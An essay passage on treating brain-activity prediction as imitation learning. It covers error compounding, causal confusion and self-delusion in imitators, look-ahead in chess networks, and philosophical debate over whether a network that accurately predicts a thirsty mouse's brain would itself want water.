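Training a network to predict brain activity is behaviour cloning, with the next moment of neural activity in place of the action. The writer Gwern Branwen described learning from brains as a kind of imitation learning in a 2018 essay, *WBE and DRL*, crediting the idea to an online commentator called starspawn0. Branwen was looking for a middle way between whole brain emulation, which would copy one brain in detail, and training a network from scratch. For example, recordings of where drivers look could help train a network to recognise which parts of a scene matter, and electrical recordings from a listener's scalp could serve as a second description of a piece of music. Because the aim is to capture what brains have in common, training would adjust a shared network a little towards each person's recordings in turn.

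Gwern conceded that simpler methods with more data usually did better at the time. But the extra neural labels matter for questions about drives, because a thirsty mouse and a mouse licking out of habit can produce the same lick. A policy trained only on behaviour receives the same label for both. If the neural activity differs, a network trained to predict it has to distinguish the two.

The essay also suggests using brain activity as a reward, which would be a different kind of training. Unlike a network that predicts signs of pleasure in someone's brain, a network rewarded for producing them would learn from the effects of its outputs. Gwern's later proposal, *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, is closer to imitation. It would give each brain region its own module, trained to reconstruct recordings from that region, while all the modules together had to reproduce signals from the whole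 brain, such as the choice it makes. Some of this might require reinforcement learning, but the network would be rewarded for matching the brain. Gwern notes that the available data are an obstacle because researchers usually record each animal with only one method, so the single-neuron data come from one mouse and the scalp recordings from another.

With richer labels, the training situations still come from the demonstrator, and this causes three well-known failures of imitation.

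### How small errors grow

An imitator that makes a mistake may reach a situation the demonstrator never met. It has no examples to follow there, so it is likely to make another mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state a limit on the damage that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

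Here $J$ is the total cost over $T$ steps (lower is better), $\hat\pi$ is the imitator and $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the imitator's action differs from the demonstrator's, averaged over the situations the demonstrator encounters. $T$ is squared because the imitator has $T$ chances to make a first mistake, and each can spoil up to $T$ steps.

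The same paper introduces DAgger, a method in which the demonstrator corrects the learner. The imitator acts, the demonstrator labels the situations it reached with the right actions, and the imitator trains again on all the data so far. If the imitator then has error rate $\varepsilon$ in the situations that it reaches itself, the limit becomes

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over afterwards.

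With $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the first limit on extra cost is 10 and the second is 0.1. This assumes that each step costs between 0 and 1 and that $u = 1$, meaning the demonstrator can recover from any single mistake at a total extra cost of at most 1. If recovery is impossible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and correction no longer improves the guarantee.

These are worst cases, but Ross and colleagues also give a formula for an example that amounts to a rollout by a model trained on one-step prediction. For the numbers above, it gives about 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 steps, compared with 0.1 on real input. This happens, for instance, when a signal has two possible values and each value depends on the one before, so one mistake makes every later value wrong until a second mistake reverses the error.

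Nobody can use DAgger fully on a mouse, because that would mean putting the mouse's brain into whatever state a rollout had drifted to and recording what the brain did next. When Xu and colleagues trained CalM partly on its own predictions, the target was still activity from a mouse whose brain had not drifted. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) describes how engineers add noise to a demonstrator's actions so that the recordings cover a wider range of states. Neuroscientists could similarly disturb a brain's activity with light and record how it recovers, which may partly substitute for DAgger.

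*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that, in the worst case, a learner that can question the demonstrator does no better than behaviour cloning. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show that cloning with the logarithmic loss can avoid the quadratic penalty when the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation and one policy serves every step. They mostly assume that some setting of the weights matches the demonstrator exactly. Brain predictors often use this loss, but neurons fire somewhat at random. Foster and colleagues find that when the demonstrator behaves randomly, the penalty can be unavoidable unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

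Imitation errors can be much worse when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a joint. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a smooth policy without randomness can have an error exponentially larger than its error on the demonstrations. This can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances die away. Demonstrations that are sufficiently spread out avoid the problem, and predicting several actions at once, called chunking, can reduce it. According to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), the error of a policy that sees only the present state can grow as $2^H$ over $H$ steps, while chunks of $k$ steps limit the growth to about $(k+1)^{H/k}$. Ignoring constant factors, chunks of four reduce the growth over 12 steps from 4,096 to about 125. POCO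 predicts 16 steps at once, which resembles chunking, but these theorems concern policies that control something, which POCO does not do.

An animal's drive also limits errors. If something knocks a thirsty mouse away from the spout, the mouse turns back because it is still thirsty. An imitator learns to turn back only if the recordings contain enough such recoveries, or if it has learned what they are for. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) measured how errors change over time in robot policies. Letting the policy choose a new action after each step often stopped an error from growing but rarely made it shrink. The paper recommends explicitly training recovery instead of expecting it to emerge from imitation.

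### Copying the wrong cause

An imitator can also predict actions well by relying on a signal that doesn't cause them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. It scores well on recordings, since the light and braking go together, but on the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light is still off. A policy trained with the dashboard covered has to respond to the pedestrian instead, so it drives better despite having less information.

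de Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the demonstrator's previous action to what the policy could see, in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. The policies with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never did. In the game of Pong they predicted held-out demonstrations better than the other policies and still played worse. The paper also reproduces results from an experiment with simulated driving, where some policies received the car's past positions:

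| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions needed | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

History improved the predictions and nearly halved the distance driven. Most brain predictors that forecast activity receive history too.

Suppose a mouse licks after the first 700 tones of a session and ignores the last 300. A network that predicts "the same as last time" is wrong about once in a thousand tones. If it then controlled a tongue, it would never stop licking. A better version would give a 1 in 700 chance that the licking stops after any given tone. It would lick for about 700 tones on average, as the mouse did, but it would stop at random, regardless of how much water it had swallowed. A rule based on thirst would improve its predictions on only about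 one tone in a thousand, so training would favor that rule only slightly. Varying the size of the drops would help, because the mouse would then stop at different times, depending on how much it had drunk.

De Haan and colleagues propose intervention as the remedy. They train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by asking the demonstrator about situations where the candidate policies disagree, or by testing policies and measuring the reward. Collecting more of the same recordings may not distinguish the candidate policies, just as more sessions with a working spout could not separate the effect of licking from that of water.

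Current systems still have this problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) gave the name "copycat problem" to one widespread form, in which a policy given past observations learns to repeat its previous action. In *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), robot policies follow a visual cue that accompanied the task in training, even when the instruction no longer matches it. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reviews many such cases, including driving policies that learn that a stopped car stays stopped. Researchers disagree about whether these failures happen because policies confuse causes or simply because they meet unfamiliar situations. Each case has needed either its own fix or the general but laborious one of questioning the demonstrator, and no fix has been shown to transfer from one case to another.

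Richer labels can reduce causal confusion. *GABRIL* (2025) does this by using recordings of where people look to steer a cloned policy towards the parts of an image that matter. Recordings of thirst neurons might do the same for a brain predictor, since they would show it a cause of the licking. But a whole-brain recording also contains many effects of the licking that the predictor could mistake for causes, such as the activity that follows when the tongue touches the spout.

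Copying the last value predicts calcium imaging data especially well, because the glow fades slowly. A network that beats POCO's baseline has learned to do more than copy, but it may still not have learned what causes the activity.

### Taking its own output as evidence

The third failure occurs when the demonstrator knew something the imitator cannot see. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. A demonstrator who knows which box holds the prize always opens that one. A model trained on these choices, but not told where the prize is, learns that whichever box gets opened contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside. It has treated its own choice as though an informed demonstrator had made it. Ortega and colleagues call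 this self-delusion.

Thirst can be the hidden fact. Suppose an engineer lets a network trained on mice control the mechanical tongue of a machine with a water tank. The tank is equally likely to be low or nearly full, and the network can't read its level. In the training data, thirsty mice licked after 90 per cent of tones and sated mice after 10 per cent. Let $z$ be the need for water, which is thirst in a mouse and a low tank in the machine, and let $a$ be a lick.

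If a real mouse licks, its thirst helped to cause the lick, so an observer should condition on it:

$$P(\text{thirsty} \mid a) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9$$

The machine's first lick has a different origin. The network gives a lick a probability of one half and draws a random number, and the tank has no influence on the result. The lick is therefore an intervention, written $do(a)$, and it leaves the probability where it was:

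$$P(\text{low tank} \mid do(a)) = P(\text{low tank}) = 0.5$$

An ordinary sequence model makes no such distinction. It receives its own lick as part of the history and updates to 90 per cent.

A valve then clicks, as it does 75 per cent of the time when the tank is nearly full and 25 per cent of the time when it is low. The training data contained a matching signal from the mouse's gut. The click should make a low tank less likely. If the network has already counted its own lick as evidence of a low tank, the odds that the tank is low are $0.9 \times 0.25$ to $0.1 \times 0.75$, or 3 to 1, compared with 1 to 3 if it leaves the lick out.

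| | Own lick counted as evidence | Own lick treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a low tank after the lick | 90% | 50% |
| After the click as well | 75% | 25% |
| Probability of licking at the next tone | 70% | 30% |

The first network will probably lick again even though the tank is probably full, and each further lick would strengthen its mistake. To an observer, this might look like strong and persistent thirst.

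Ortega and colleagues ran a similar comparison with five slot machines. One paid out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The demonstrator knew which machine was best and chose it 60 per cent of the time. When the imitator conditioned on its own choices, it settled mainly on a wrong machine in two of three 20-round runs. When it treated its choices as interventions, it tried more machines at first and was mostly playing the best one by the end of all three runs. These six runs only illustrate the effect, but the mathematical argument does not depend on them.

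More recordings of the same kind would not remove this bias, however capable the network, because the bias comes from the missing variable. The demonstrator can remove it by stating, during training, the right action after each of the imitator's own choices. Ortega and colleagues considered the problem open when only recordings are available, and research on it continues. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) starts from the same mismatch. Demonstrations show what happens when the expert acts, but imitation requires knowing what happens when the imitator acts. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) connects this failure with the brake light by treating whatever made the driver brake as a hidden cause of both the braking and the light.

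The bias becomes small when the observations reveal the hidden fact. If a network received a reliable reading of the tank, its own licks would add no information about it. Recordings of thirst neurons could provide this reading during training, but they help later only if the machine has a signal that works the same way. In a pure rollout, though, conditioning on earlier outputs is correct because there is no actual tank to infer incorrectly. An early lick makes it more likely that the rollout depicts a thirsty mouse.

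Language models show a related pattern. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that models made more errors when their own past errors were in the context. Asking the models to check themselves did not fully fix this, but removing older turns helped. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which summarises the experiments, larger models had the problem too, but letting models reason before answering removed it. This may happen because a history full of mistakes looks like the work of a careless author, so the model predicts more mistakes.

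### What chess networks learned from strong play

These failures suggest that imitators learn surface regularities but not the purpose behind them. But sometimes the best way to predict a demonstrator is to work out what would achieve the demonstrator's goal. Chess is a good test case because new games soon reach positions that no training set contains, and a strong move often makes sense only in light of the moves that follow.

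Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks on the chess program Stockfish 16's evaluations of positions from 10 million human games. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people and solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles. It ran no search program while playing. The network was not strictly an imitator, because it learned from 15.3 billion estimates of how likely each legal move was to win. A simple rule then picked the move with the highest estimate, so the aim of winning was partly in the labels and partly in the rule.

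Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks to compare methods. One trained to copy Stockfish's moves solved 65.7 per cent of 1,000 puzzles, while one trained to predict the value of each move solved 83.3 per cent. The second had about 30 times as much data, but with equal amounts the first was still roughly 250 rating points weaker. This is likely because copying shows a network which move was best but not how bad the others were. Even so, the copying network solved most of the puzzles, few of which had appeared in its training data.

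The value-predicting networks estimated the chance of winning well but did not always play consistently towards a win. Stockfish's labels gave every position with a forced checkmate the same value, 100 per cent, so in overwhelming positions the networks chose almost at random among winning moves. Sometimes they switched between plans until the game was drawn. Ruoss and colleagues had to use Stockfish itself to finish such games.

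*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a network that did learn by imitation. Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with a search that tries out possible continuations, but the paper studies the network alone. The network had learned, by supervised training, to match the output of searches run by an earlier version of Leela. The demonstrator was therefore a search for winning moves that had improved through self-play.

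Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. They altered each position slightly, usually by one piece, so that the best move changed. Then, as the network processed the original position, they replaced its internal activity for a single square with the activity from the altered position. The square to which the player would move a piece on the next turn, after the opponent's reply, mattered far more than almost all others. Replacing the activity there lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut its probability from 50 to 13 per cent. The largest effect among the unrelated squares averaged 0.55. A simple decoder could also identify the destination of that future move from the network's activity with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random weights.

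So the network had learned to consider its own later moves when choosing the present one. The evidence comes from hard puzzles that the network solved, with a single line of play examined in each. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extends this evidence to alternative lines and to positions up to seven moves ahead, but finds that the look-ahead depends strongly on the position.

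A network can perform a computation without that computation controlling its output. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found 8,648 puzzles in which the same network's middle layers favoured the correct move but it output a different one. Look-ahead worked normally in these positions, but later layers overrode it, usually in favour of a safer move when the solution was a sacrifice. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity to weaken this preference for safety, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. The network acquired both the preference and the look-ahead from the same training, and safe moves are usually right.

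| Network | What it learned to predict | Trained by imitation? |
|---|---|---|
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | Stockfish's estimate of each move's chance of winning | No |
| Small cloned network of Ruoss and colleagues | Stockfish's chosen move | Yes |
| Leela's network, studied by Jenner, Cruz and Sandmann | The moves that an earlier Leela's search favoured | Yes, with a search as demonstrator |

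The network looks ahead for ways to win because the earlier Leela, which it learned to imitate, played to win. If the earlier Leela had searched for ways to lose, the same training would presumably have produced look-ahead for losing. Nothing on the board can indicate that the player would rather lose, so the network's aim stays the same in every game. In that respect, it is more like a brain predictor trained on one ambitious person than like a language model.

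### When an imitator learns more than habits

Psychologists call an action a habit when an animal keeps performing it after the outcome has lost its value. An imitator has learned only habits, in a similar sense, if its outputs depend on cues and past actions alone. Its computation is goal-like if it represents an outcome and selects actions that would bring it about in the current situation, even one the recordings never covered.

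A network hardly needs goal-like computation to predict licking after a tone. It can use the tone, the last few licks and some estimate of thirst. CalM's mice chose between left and right, and a network might predict that choice from a cue and a learned association. Good forecasts in such tasks are therefore weak evidence of goal-like computation, even when the animal was acting for a goal.

A maze could instead have 20 doors that the experimenters open and close between trials, with water in a different place each time. The doors alone would allow more than a million layouts, so 10,000 trials would cover less than one per cent of them. If a thirsty mouse knew the layout and took short routes to the water, the most accurate way to predict its turns in a new layout would be to work out a route. A large enough network trained on enough varied trials might learn to do this, as Leela's network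 learned to look ahead. It would also have to receive or infer the layout and the water's position. If the mouse smelled the water and the network's input contained no information about the smell, the network could only learn which way mice tend to turn.

The network would need similarly varied recordings to learn about thirst. If the mice had drunk different amounts and licked at both wet and dry spouts, a rule such as "lick because it licked before" would fail often enough for training to replace it with one that tracked the need for water. The network could then use both the mouse's thirst and the water's location, predicting a route to the water for a thirsty mouse and aimless wandering for a sated one.

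Even this network would differ from one trained to collect water. Suppose the mouse forgot one closed door in ten and walked into a dead end. Reinforcement learning would favour remembering every door. The imitator would score best by predicting the wrong turn as often as the mouse took it. If it controlled a body in the maze, it would walk into the dead end too.

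## Whether reproducing a want amounts to having one

An imitator that follows the mouse into a dead end has copied its mistakes along with its thirst. Suppose the copy became almost perfect. Someone who thinks the network would then want water can argue like this:

1. Whether a system wants something depends on its causal organisation, meaning how its parts affect one another and respond to inputs, whatever the parts consist of.
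2. A network can predict a brain accurately enough, in every condition, only by reproducing the brain's causal organisation.
3. So a network that predicts accurately enough wants what the brain wants.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. The conditions in "in every condition" include dry spouts, water delivered straight to the stomach and thirst neurons switched on by light. No existing brain predictor comes close to meeting that requirement.

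### What counts as the same organisation

*A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers, 2012) states the idea behind the first premise precisely. A physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. Each formal state must correspond to a type of physical state, and the physical states must reliably cause one another as the formal rules specify.

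The toy animal gets thirstier by 1 at each step, licks when its thirst is above 5, and loses 3 units of thirst with each drop of water. If thirst can have any of 21 values, from 0 to 20, and each step either brings water or doesn't, there are 42 combinations, each with its own rule for what happens next. A system implements the toy animal only if it would follow all 42 rules, including those for situations that never come up. A recording of the animal at a dry spout shows its thirst going 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, which matches five of the rules. But playing back the recording does not implement the animal, because adding water would not change the thirst values. The repaired network, which learned from both working and dry spouts, does respond to its water input.

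The requirement to follow every rule is also a reply to the philosopher John Searle's claim that any object runs any program under a suitable interpretation, so that even his wall runs a word processor. Chalmers considers a computation with 1,000 parts that can each take ten values. It has at least $10^{1000}$ rules, and a wall has practically no chance of following them all. So whether a network shares a mouse's organisation is a question of fact, though a very hard one to answer.

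Chalmers argues that mental properties are organisational invariants, meaning they survive any change that preserves the pattern of causal interaction, such as replacing neurons with chips that do the same job. Digestion is not an organisational invariant, because a computer could implement whatever computation a stomach implements without digesting anything.

### Storms, sums and thermostats

Searle argued in 1980 that we have no more reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand than to expect a simulated storm to make anyone wet. In his best-known example, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for matching Chinese characters. The person produces good answers in Chinese without understanding any of them.

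Some critics replied that a program could simulate every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle then imagined a man operating a system of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse. The man looks up which valves to turn, and the right answer comes out at the end. Searle argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the system copies the pattern of neuron firing but lacks the brain's power to cause mental states. He allowed that materials other than neurons might have this power, but denied that anything could get it just by running the right program.

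Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, applies the same reasoning to Chalmers's account. A computer can simulate the causal structure of a furnace, but the simulation produces no heat, because heating is a dynamical property, not a computational one. Harnad thinks cognition is like heating in this respect.

Functionalists usually reply that some simulations are instances of what they simulate. A program that simulates someone multiplying 7 by 8 has to multiply 7 by 8. So we need to know whether thirst is more like multiplication in this respect or more like a storm, which a program can simulate without producing any wind or rain.

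Thirst regulates real water, but simulating it is more like simulating a thermostat than simulating a storm. A rollout in which a simulated mouse drinks its fill doesn't change the osmolality of any real blood, but thirst neurons don't supply water either. They respond to a signal about water and influence what the animal does next. A simulated thermostat connected to a real thermometer and a real boiler will control a room's temperature as well as any other thermostat, whereas a simulated furnace won't heat the room however it is connected, apart from a little warmth from the computer. The thirst variable in the repaired network would likewise control real drinking if someone gave it a real spout and a signal for each drop.

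Thirst also persists when it fails to regulate anything. A patient too weak to swallow still wants water, and in an experiment by Allen and colleagues, sated mice worked for water when light activated their thirst neurons. Neither case would be possible if wanting water were the same thing as keeping the blood at the right concentration. Searle's storm is therefore a poor comparison for the part of thirst that controls behaviour.

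In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) accepts that functionalism is plausible for beliefs but finds it much less plausible for motivation, because being motivated seems to involve feeling a certain way. Whether a network could have such feelings depends on what makes a state conscious. On one theory, a state becomes conscious when the mind has a thought about it; on another, when many other mental processes can use it. A computer could in principle meet either condition. A third theory ties consciousness to the specific biology of neurons, and if it is right, a network might have everything about thirst except the unpleasantness. Mandelbaum claims only that nobody has ruled out the biological theory.

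Mandelbaum's other worry concerns neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how neurons respond. They affect every neuron and synapse in the worm *C. elegans* but don't appear in a wiring diagram, so someone who copied a brain's wiring would leave out much of what governs its moods and motives. This is less of a problem for a brain predictor, which learns from activity that the chemicals have already influenced and so could capture their effects without representing them. But a functionalist might decide that the organisation that matters for wanting is in the chemistry, below the level of whole neurons. That would preserve the first premise but weaken the second, because recordings of spikes or calcium reveal little about the chemistry.

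### A predictor with a table inside

The second premise is that accurate enough prediction requires the brain's organisation. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) described a machine that seems to refute claims of this kind. The number of conversations two parties could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Block imagines a very large team of programmers listing the ones in which the second party always replies sensibly. During a conversation, the machine finds a stored one that begins the same way and types its next line. It can keep up a sensible conversation on any subject, but Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He extends the example to a robot that behaves like a person in all situations, on the assumption that its senses can distinguish only a finite number of inputs.

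In principle, a perfect predictor of a brain's activity need not be organised anything like a thirsty brain. It could be a table that lists every possible history of recorded activity, along with the correct probabilities for what comes next. The entries would not affect one another, and nothing in the table would build up while the mouse went without water.

In practice nobody could build the table. If 100 neurons each either fire or stay silent at every step, there are $2^{1000}$ possible histories of ten steps, or about $10^{301}$, compared with roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. A year of continuous recording at 1,000 steps a second would supply about $3 \times 10^{10}$ histories, so a table built from that recording would lack nearly every new history. A network such as OmniMouse has to make predictions for histories it was not trained on, which it can do only by using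 regularities in the data. In a thirsty mouse's brain, one such regularity is that activity changes as the mouse goes without water and changes back once it drinks. The chess networks of Ruoss and colleagues also had to use regularities to handle positions they were not trained on.

Block expects readers to object that his machine is possible only in a strange sense. But he was attacking the claim that behaviour alone could ever guarantee intelligence, and pointing to the machine's size does not defend that claim. It better defends the second premise, if that premise covers only networks that someone could train. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects Block's conclusion for another reason, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

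Excluding tables does not quite save the second premise, because small systems can also differ inside while behaving identically. The toy animal keeps track of one number, its thirst. Another system could start with the same thirst, $n_0$, and keep two totals, the steps so far ($t$) and the drops received ($W$), licking whenever

$$n_0 + t - 3W > 5$$

The system would lick at exactly the same moments as the toy animal in every situation. But both of its totals only increase, so neither behaves like thirst. Only their combination does, and the system recalculates it for each decision. Chalmers's definition compares systems part by part, so under it the system and the animal differ in their detailed organisation and share an organisation only at a coarser level.

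Block's view leaves room for such differences. He imagines Martians whose minds process information quite differently from ours and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. A defender of the argument could therefore require only that the network have some organisation that can support thirst, even if it differs from the mouse's. But the accounts of desire disagree about which organisations can.

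### Mitelut's neural emulators

Mitelut (2024), in *A theory of neural emulators*, defends something close to the whole argument. A neural emulator is a model that learns to predict an animal's behaviour and the activity of its nervous system together. In simplified notation, it has three parts:

$$w_t = R(w_{t-1}, s_{t-1}), \qquad \text{behaviour}_t = E^b(w_t), \qquad \text{reported experience}_t = E^c(w_t)$$

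Here $w_t$ is the activity of the recorded pieces of brain at time $t$, and $s$ is the stimuli. The function $R$ predicts the next activity, as a brain predictor does. $E^b$ maps activity to behaviour, and $E^c$ maps it to whatever the subject would report experiencing. Training fits all three functions to data without requiring anyone to know how the brain works.

An ideal emulator would learn from unlimited recordings at any level of detail. Mitelut adopts as an axiom that no empirical test could distinguish the emulator's behaviour or conscious states from those of the original animal. But Mitelut says consciousness is present in an ideal emulator "by definition", so the axiom can't persuade anyone who doubts it. $E^c$ learns from reports, and perfectly predicting that a person will say "I'm thirsty" wouldn't settle whether the model is thirsty.

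The emulators that people could build, which Mitelut calls scalable, would learn from coarser recordings and improve with more detail and more data. Recording 15 rodents for two years, from 128 places in the brain and 1,000 times a second, would yield about 120 trillion numbers, comparable to Mitelut's estimate for the text that trained GPT-4. This comparison overstates how much information the recordings would hold, because brain signals change little from one millisecond to the next and each of the 128 signals would blend the activity of a great many cells. That blending could easily hide the activity of the thirst neurons in the median preoptic nucleus.

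To explain why a predictor might have experiences at all, Mitelut proposes the path-independence conjecture, which holds that behaviour and conscious states depend on what the neurons are doing and not on what made them do it. Suppose that brain states $S_1$ and $S_2$ together produce a conscious state $C$, and that earlier states $P_1$ and $P_2$ normally produce $S_1$ and $S_2$. Then

$$C \perp (P_1, P_2) \mid (S_1, S_2)$$

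which means that once $S_1$ and $S_2$ are in place, $P_1$ and $P_2$ make no further difference to $C$. An electrode that put the brain into $S_1$ and $S_2$ would therefore produce the same experience.

There is evidence that outside causes can produce mental states, including desires. Surgeons who stimulate the brains of awake patients can evoke emotions, images and speech, and stimulation has given some people a desire or "will to act". Researchers have used light to make mice behave as if they had seen something, and to reactivate the cells that stored a positive memory. The thirst experiments by Allen and colleagues are another example.

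In all these cases, though, the electrode or the light starts a process that a living brain then carries out. The light only made thirst neurons fire in a mouse whose brain already had everything else it needed to be thirsty. According to the conjecture, the causes of $S_1$ and $S_2$ don't matter. Applying it to a brain predictor requires the further assumption that $S_1$ and $S_2$ could be numbers in a computer. Mitelut concedes that showing outside stimulation can trigger some neural states is not enough, and that emulators must also learn to capture and replicate causality.

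The conjecture is also hard to reconcile with the premise that wanting depends on causal organisation. In one of Mitelut's thought experiments, someone cuts the connections into a small circuit and drives its neurons artificially so that they fire exactly as before. Mitelut thinks this could be extended to a whole brain without changing what its owner experiences. But if each neuron fired because of its own electrode, no neuron would affect any other, and the brain would have lost the organisation that Chalmers thinks matters. It would be more like the playback of the toy animal at the dry spout. An argument that an accurate predictor has desires can rely on the network's organisation or on its passing through the right sequence of states, but these are different arguments, and the second implies that a replayed recording would be thirsty too.

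### Predicting from activity and predicting from structure

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online dialogue from late 2023, mainly concerns a plan by a researcher known as davidad to slice a human brain, image it with a huge number of microscopes and simulate the result. The host, who writes as jacobjacob, asked about a possible shortcut, copying people by training a giant transformer (the kind of network behind language models) to predict their neural activity instead of words.

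Lisa Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was intrigued but doubtful. She suspected the main obstacle would be getting enough good brain recordings. She also wondered whether training would constrain the network to human thought processes or produce a different process that had similar inputs and outputs but behaved unpredictably in situations not covered in training.

Davidad largely agreed. He thought brain activity was slightly better training material than text because it reveals more about the processes that generate behaviour, but that the network could still generalise wrongly. He argued that a network trained on activity predicts inductively, by extending patterns it has seen, so its predictions in a new situation depend on which patterns it extends. A simulation built from the physical structure that produces the activity can instead predict deductively, by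 working out what follows from that structure.

A network trained only on working spouts can be wrong about a dry one. A simulation that included the osmolality receptors and the blood they sense would show thirst continuing to rise, because no simulated water would have reached the blood. The right answer could not be deduced from the brain alone, because even an excellent brain scan does not show how much water the gut absorbs.

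Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, was more optimistic. He asked whether such systems would be human-like or merely "humanish", meaning that they would look and behave like people but work differently. He guessed that they would be human-like, on the principle, which he credits to Dennett, that for many things the simplest way to fake being one is to be one. He also expected that researchers could check whether a system's responses had the same causes as a person's.

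How far Dennett's principle helps depends on what the network has to fake. If a mouse always loses interest after about 700 tones, the simplest way to fake that is with a timer. If the recordings are more varied, the simplest way is probably to keep track of water. So Thiergart's doubt and Sandberg's guess could both be right about networks trained on different data.

In the discussion that followed, davidad added that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. This limitation would matter most for accounts that tie wanting to reward learning.

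### Copying without understanding

Steven Byrnes, whose theory of the steering subsystem appeared earlier, replied the day after the dialogue with *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). He doubts that anyone will copy a brain by measuring its neurons and connections without working out what they are for. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that this should be possible. Because brains evolved to process signals, he reasoned, the parts that carry the signals should be fairly separate from the rest of the biology, which is why artificial ears work.

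Byrnes replies with cases in which the biology is harder to explain. During suckling, oxytocin neurons in the hypothalamus fire together every few minutes, and each burst releases a pulse of oxytocin that triggers the release of milk. This behaviour is easy to describe, but explaining it from the properties of single neurons took decades, partly because the cells communicate by releasing chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. Researchers have also spent decades studying a circuit of about thirty neurons that controls part of the lobster's gut, and still can't fully explain the circuit's behaviour. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers still can't simulate everything it does.

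These are mostly problems for people who build a brain up from its parts. A brain predictor learns from the activity itself, so nobody would need to work out how oxytocin cells synchronise in order to predict when they fire. A commenter on Byrnes's post made this argument for copying whole animals. The commenter wrote that recordings of a brain's inputs and outputs indirectly contain the structure that produced them, and that a network trained on enough recordings can recover some of that structure. The commenter proposed starting with a mouse in a laboratory full of cameras and sensors, and training a network to control a simulated mouse body.

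One of Byrnes's examples does affect predictors. An animal that feels sick a few hours after eating something new will avoid that food later, but it won't if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. Two chemical processes seem to explain this timing. They begin 15 to 30 minutes after the taste, and one winds down after about three hours and the other after about eight. POCO and CalM receive far shorter histories, so neither could link the aversion to the meal unless the current activity carried some trace of the meal.

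More fundamentally, Byrnes argues that people who don't know what a circuit is for can't tell whether they have left out something important. Someone who knows that thirst tracks water will think of testing a network with a dry spout. Without that knowledge, a researcher who has a good score on held-out recordings may never think of the test, and would then believe that a network that has learned to stop after 700 tones is complete.

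### The weights, a running simulation or a simulation with a body

Even if the argument works, its conclusion is about "a network", which can mean the weights, one running simulation, or a simulation together with a body.

The weights are the weakest candidate for wanting anything. While they sit on a disk as a file of numbers, no state in the file causes another, so on Chalmers's definition it does not implement a mouse's organisation. Mitelut likewise treats an emulator as the model together with its operation on a computer. At most, the weights specify a system that would get thirsty if someone ran it, much as a mouse's wiring would still specify one if all activity in it had stopped.

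A running simulation does have states that cause other states, but it matters which states cause which. In an example from Block that fits one-step prediction fairly well, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly by passing each one's moves to the other. The good play comes from the grandmasters, just as most of the thirst in one-step prediction comes from the mouse. The network does more than Jones, since it has to work out the next moment, but its forecast of thirst leads to later thirst only in a rollout, where its predictions become its next inputs.

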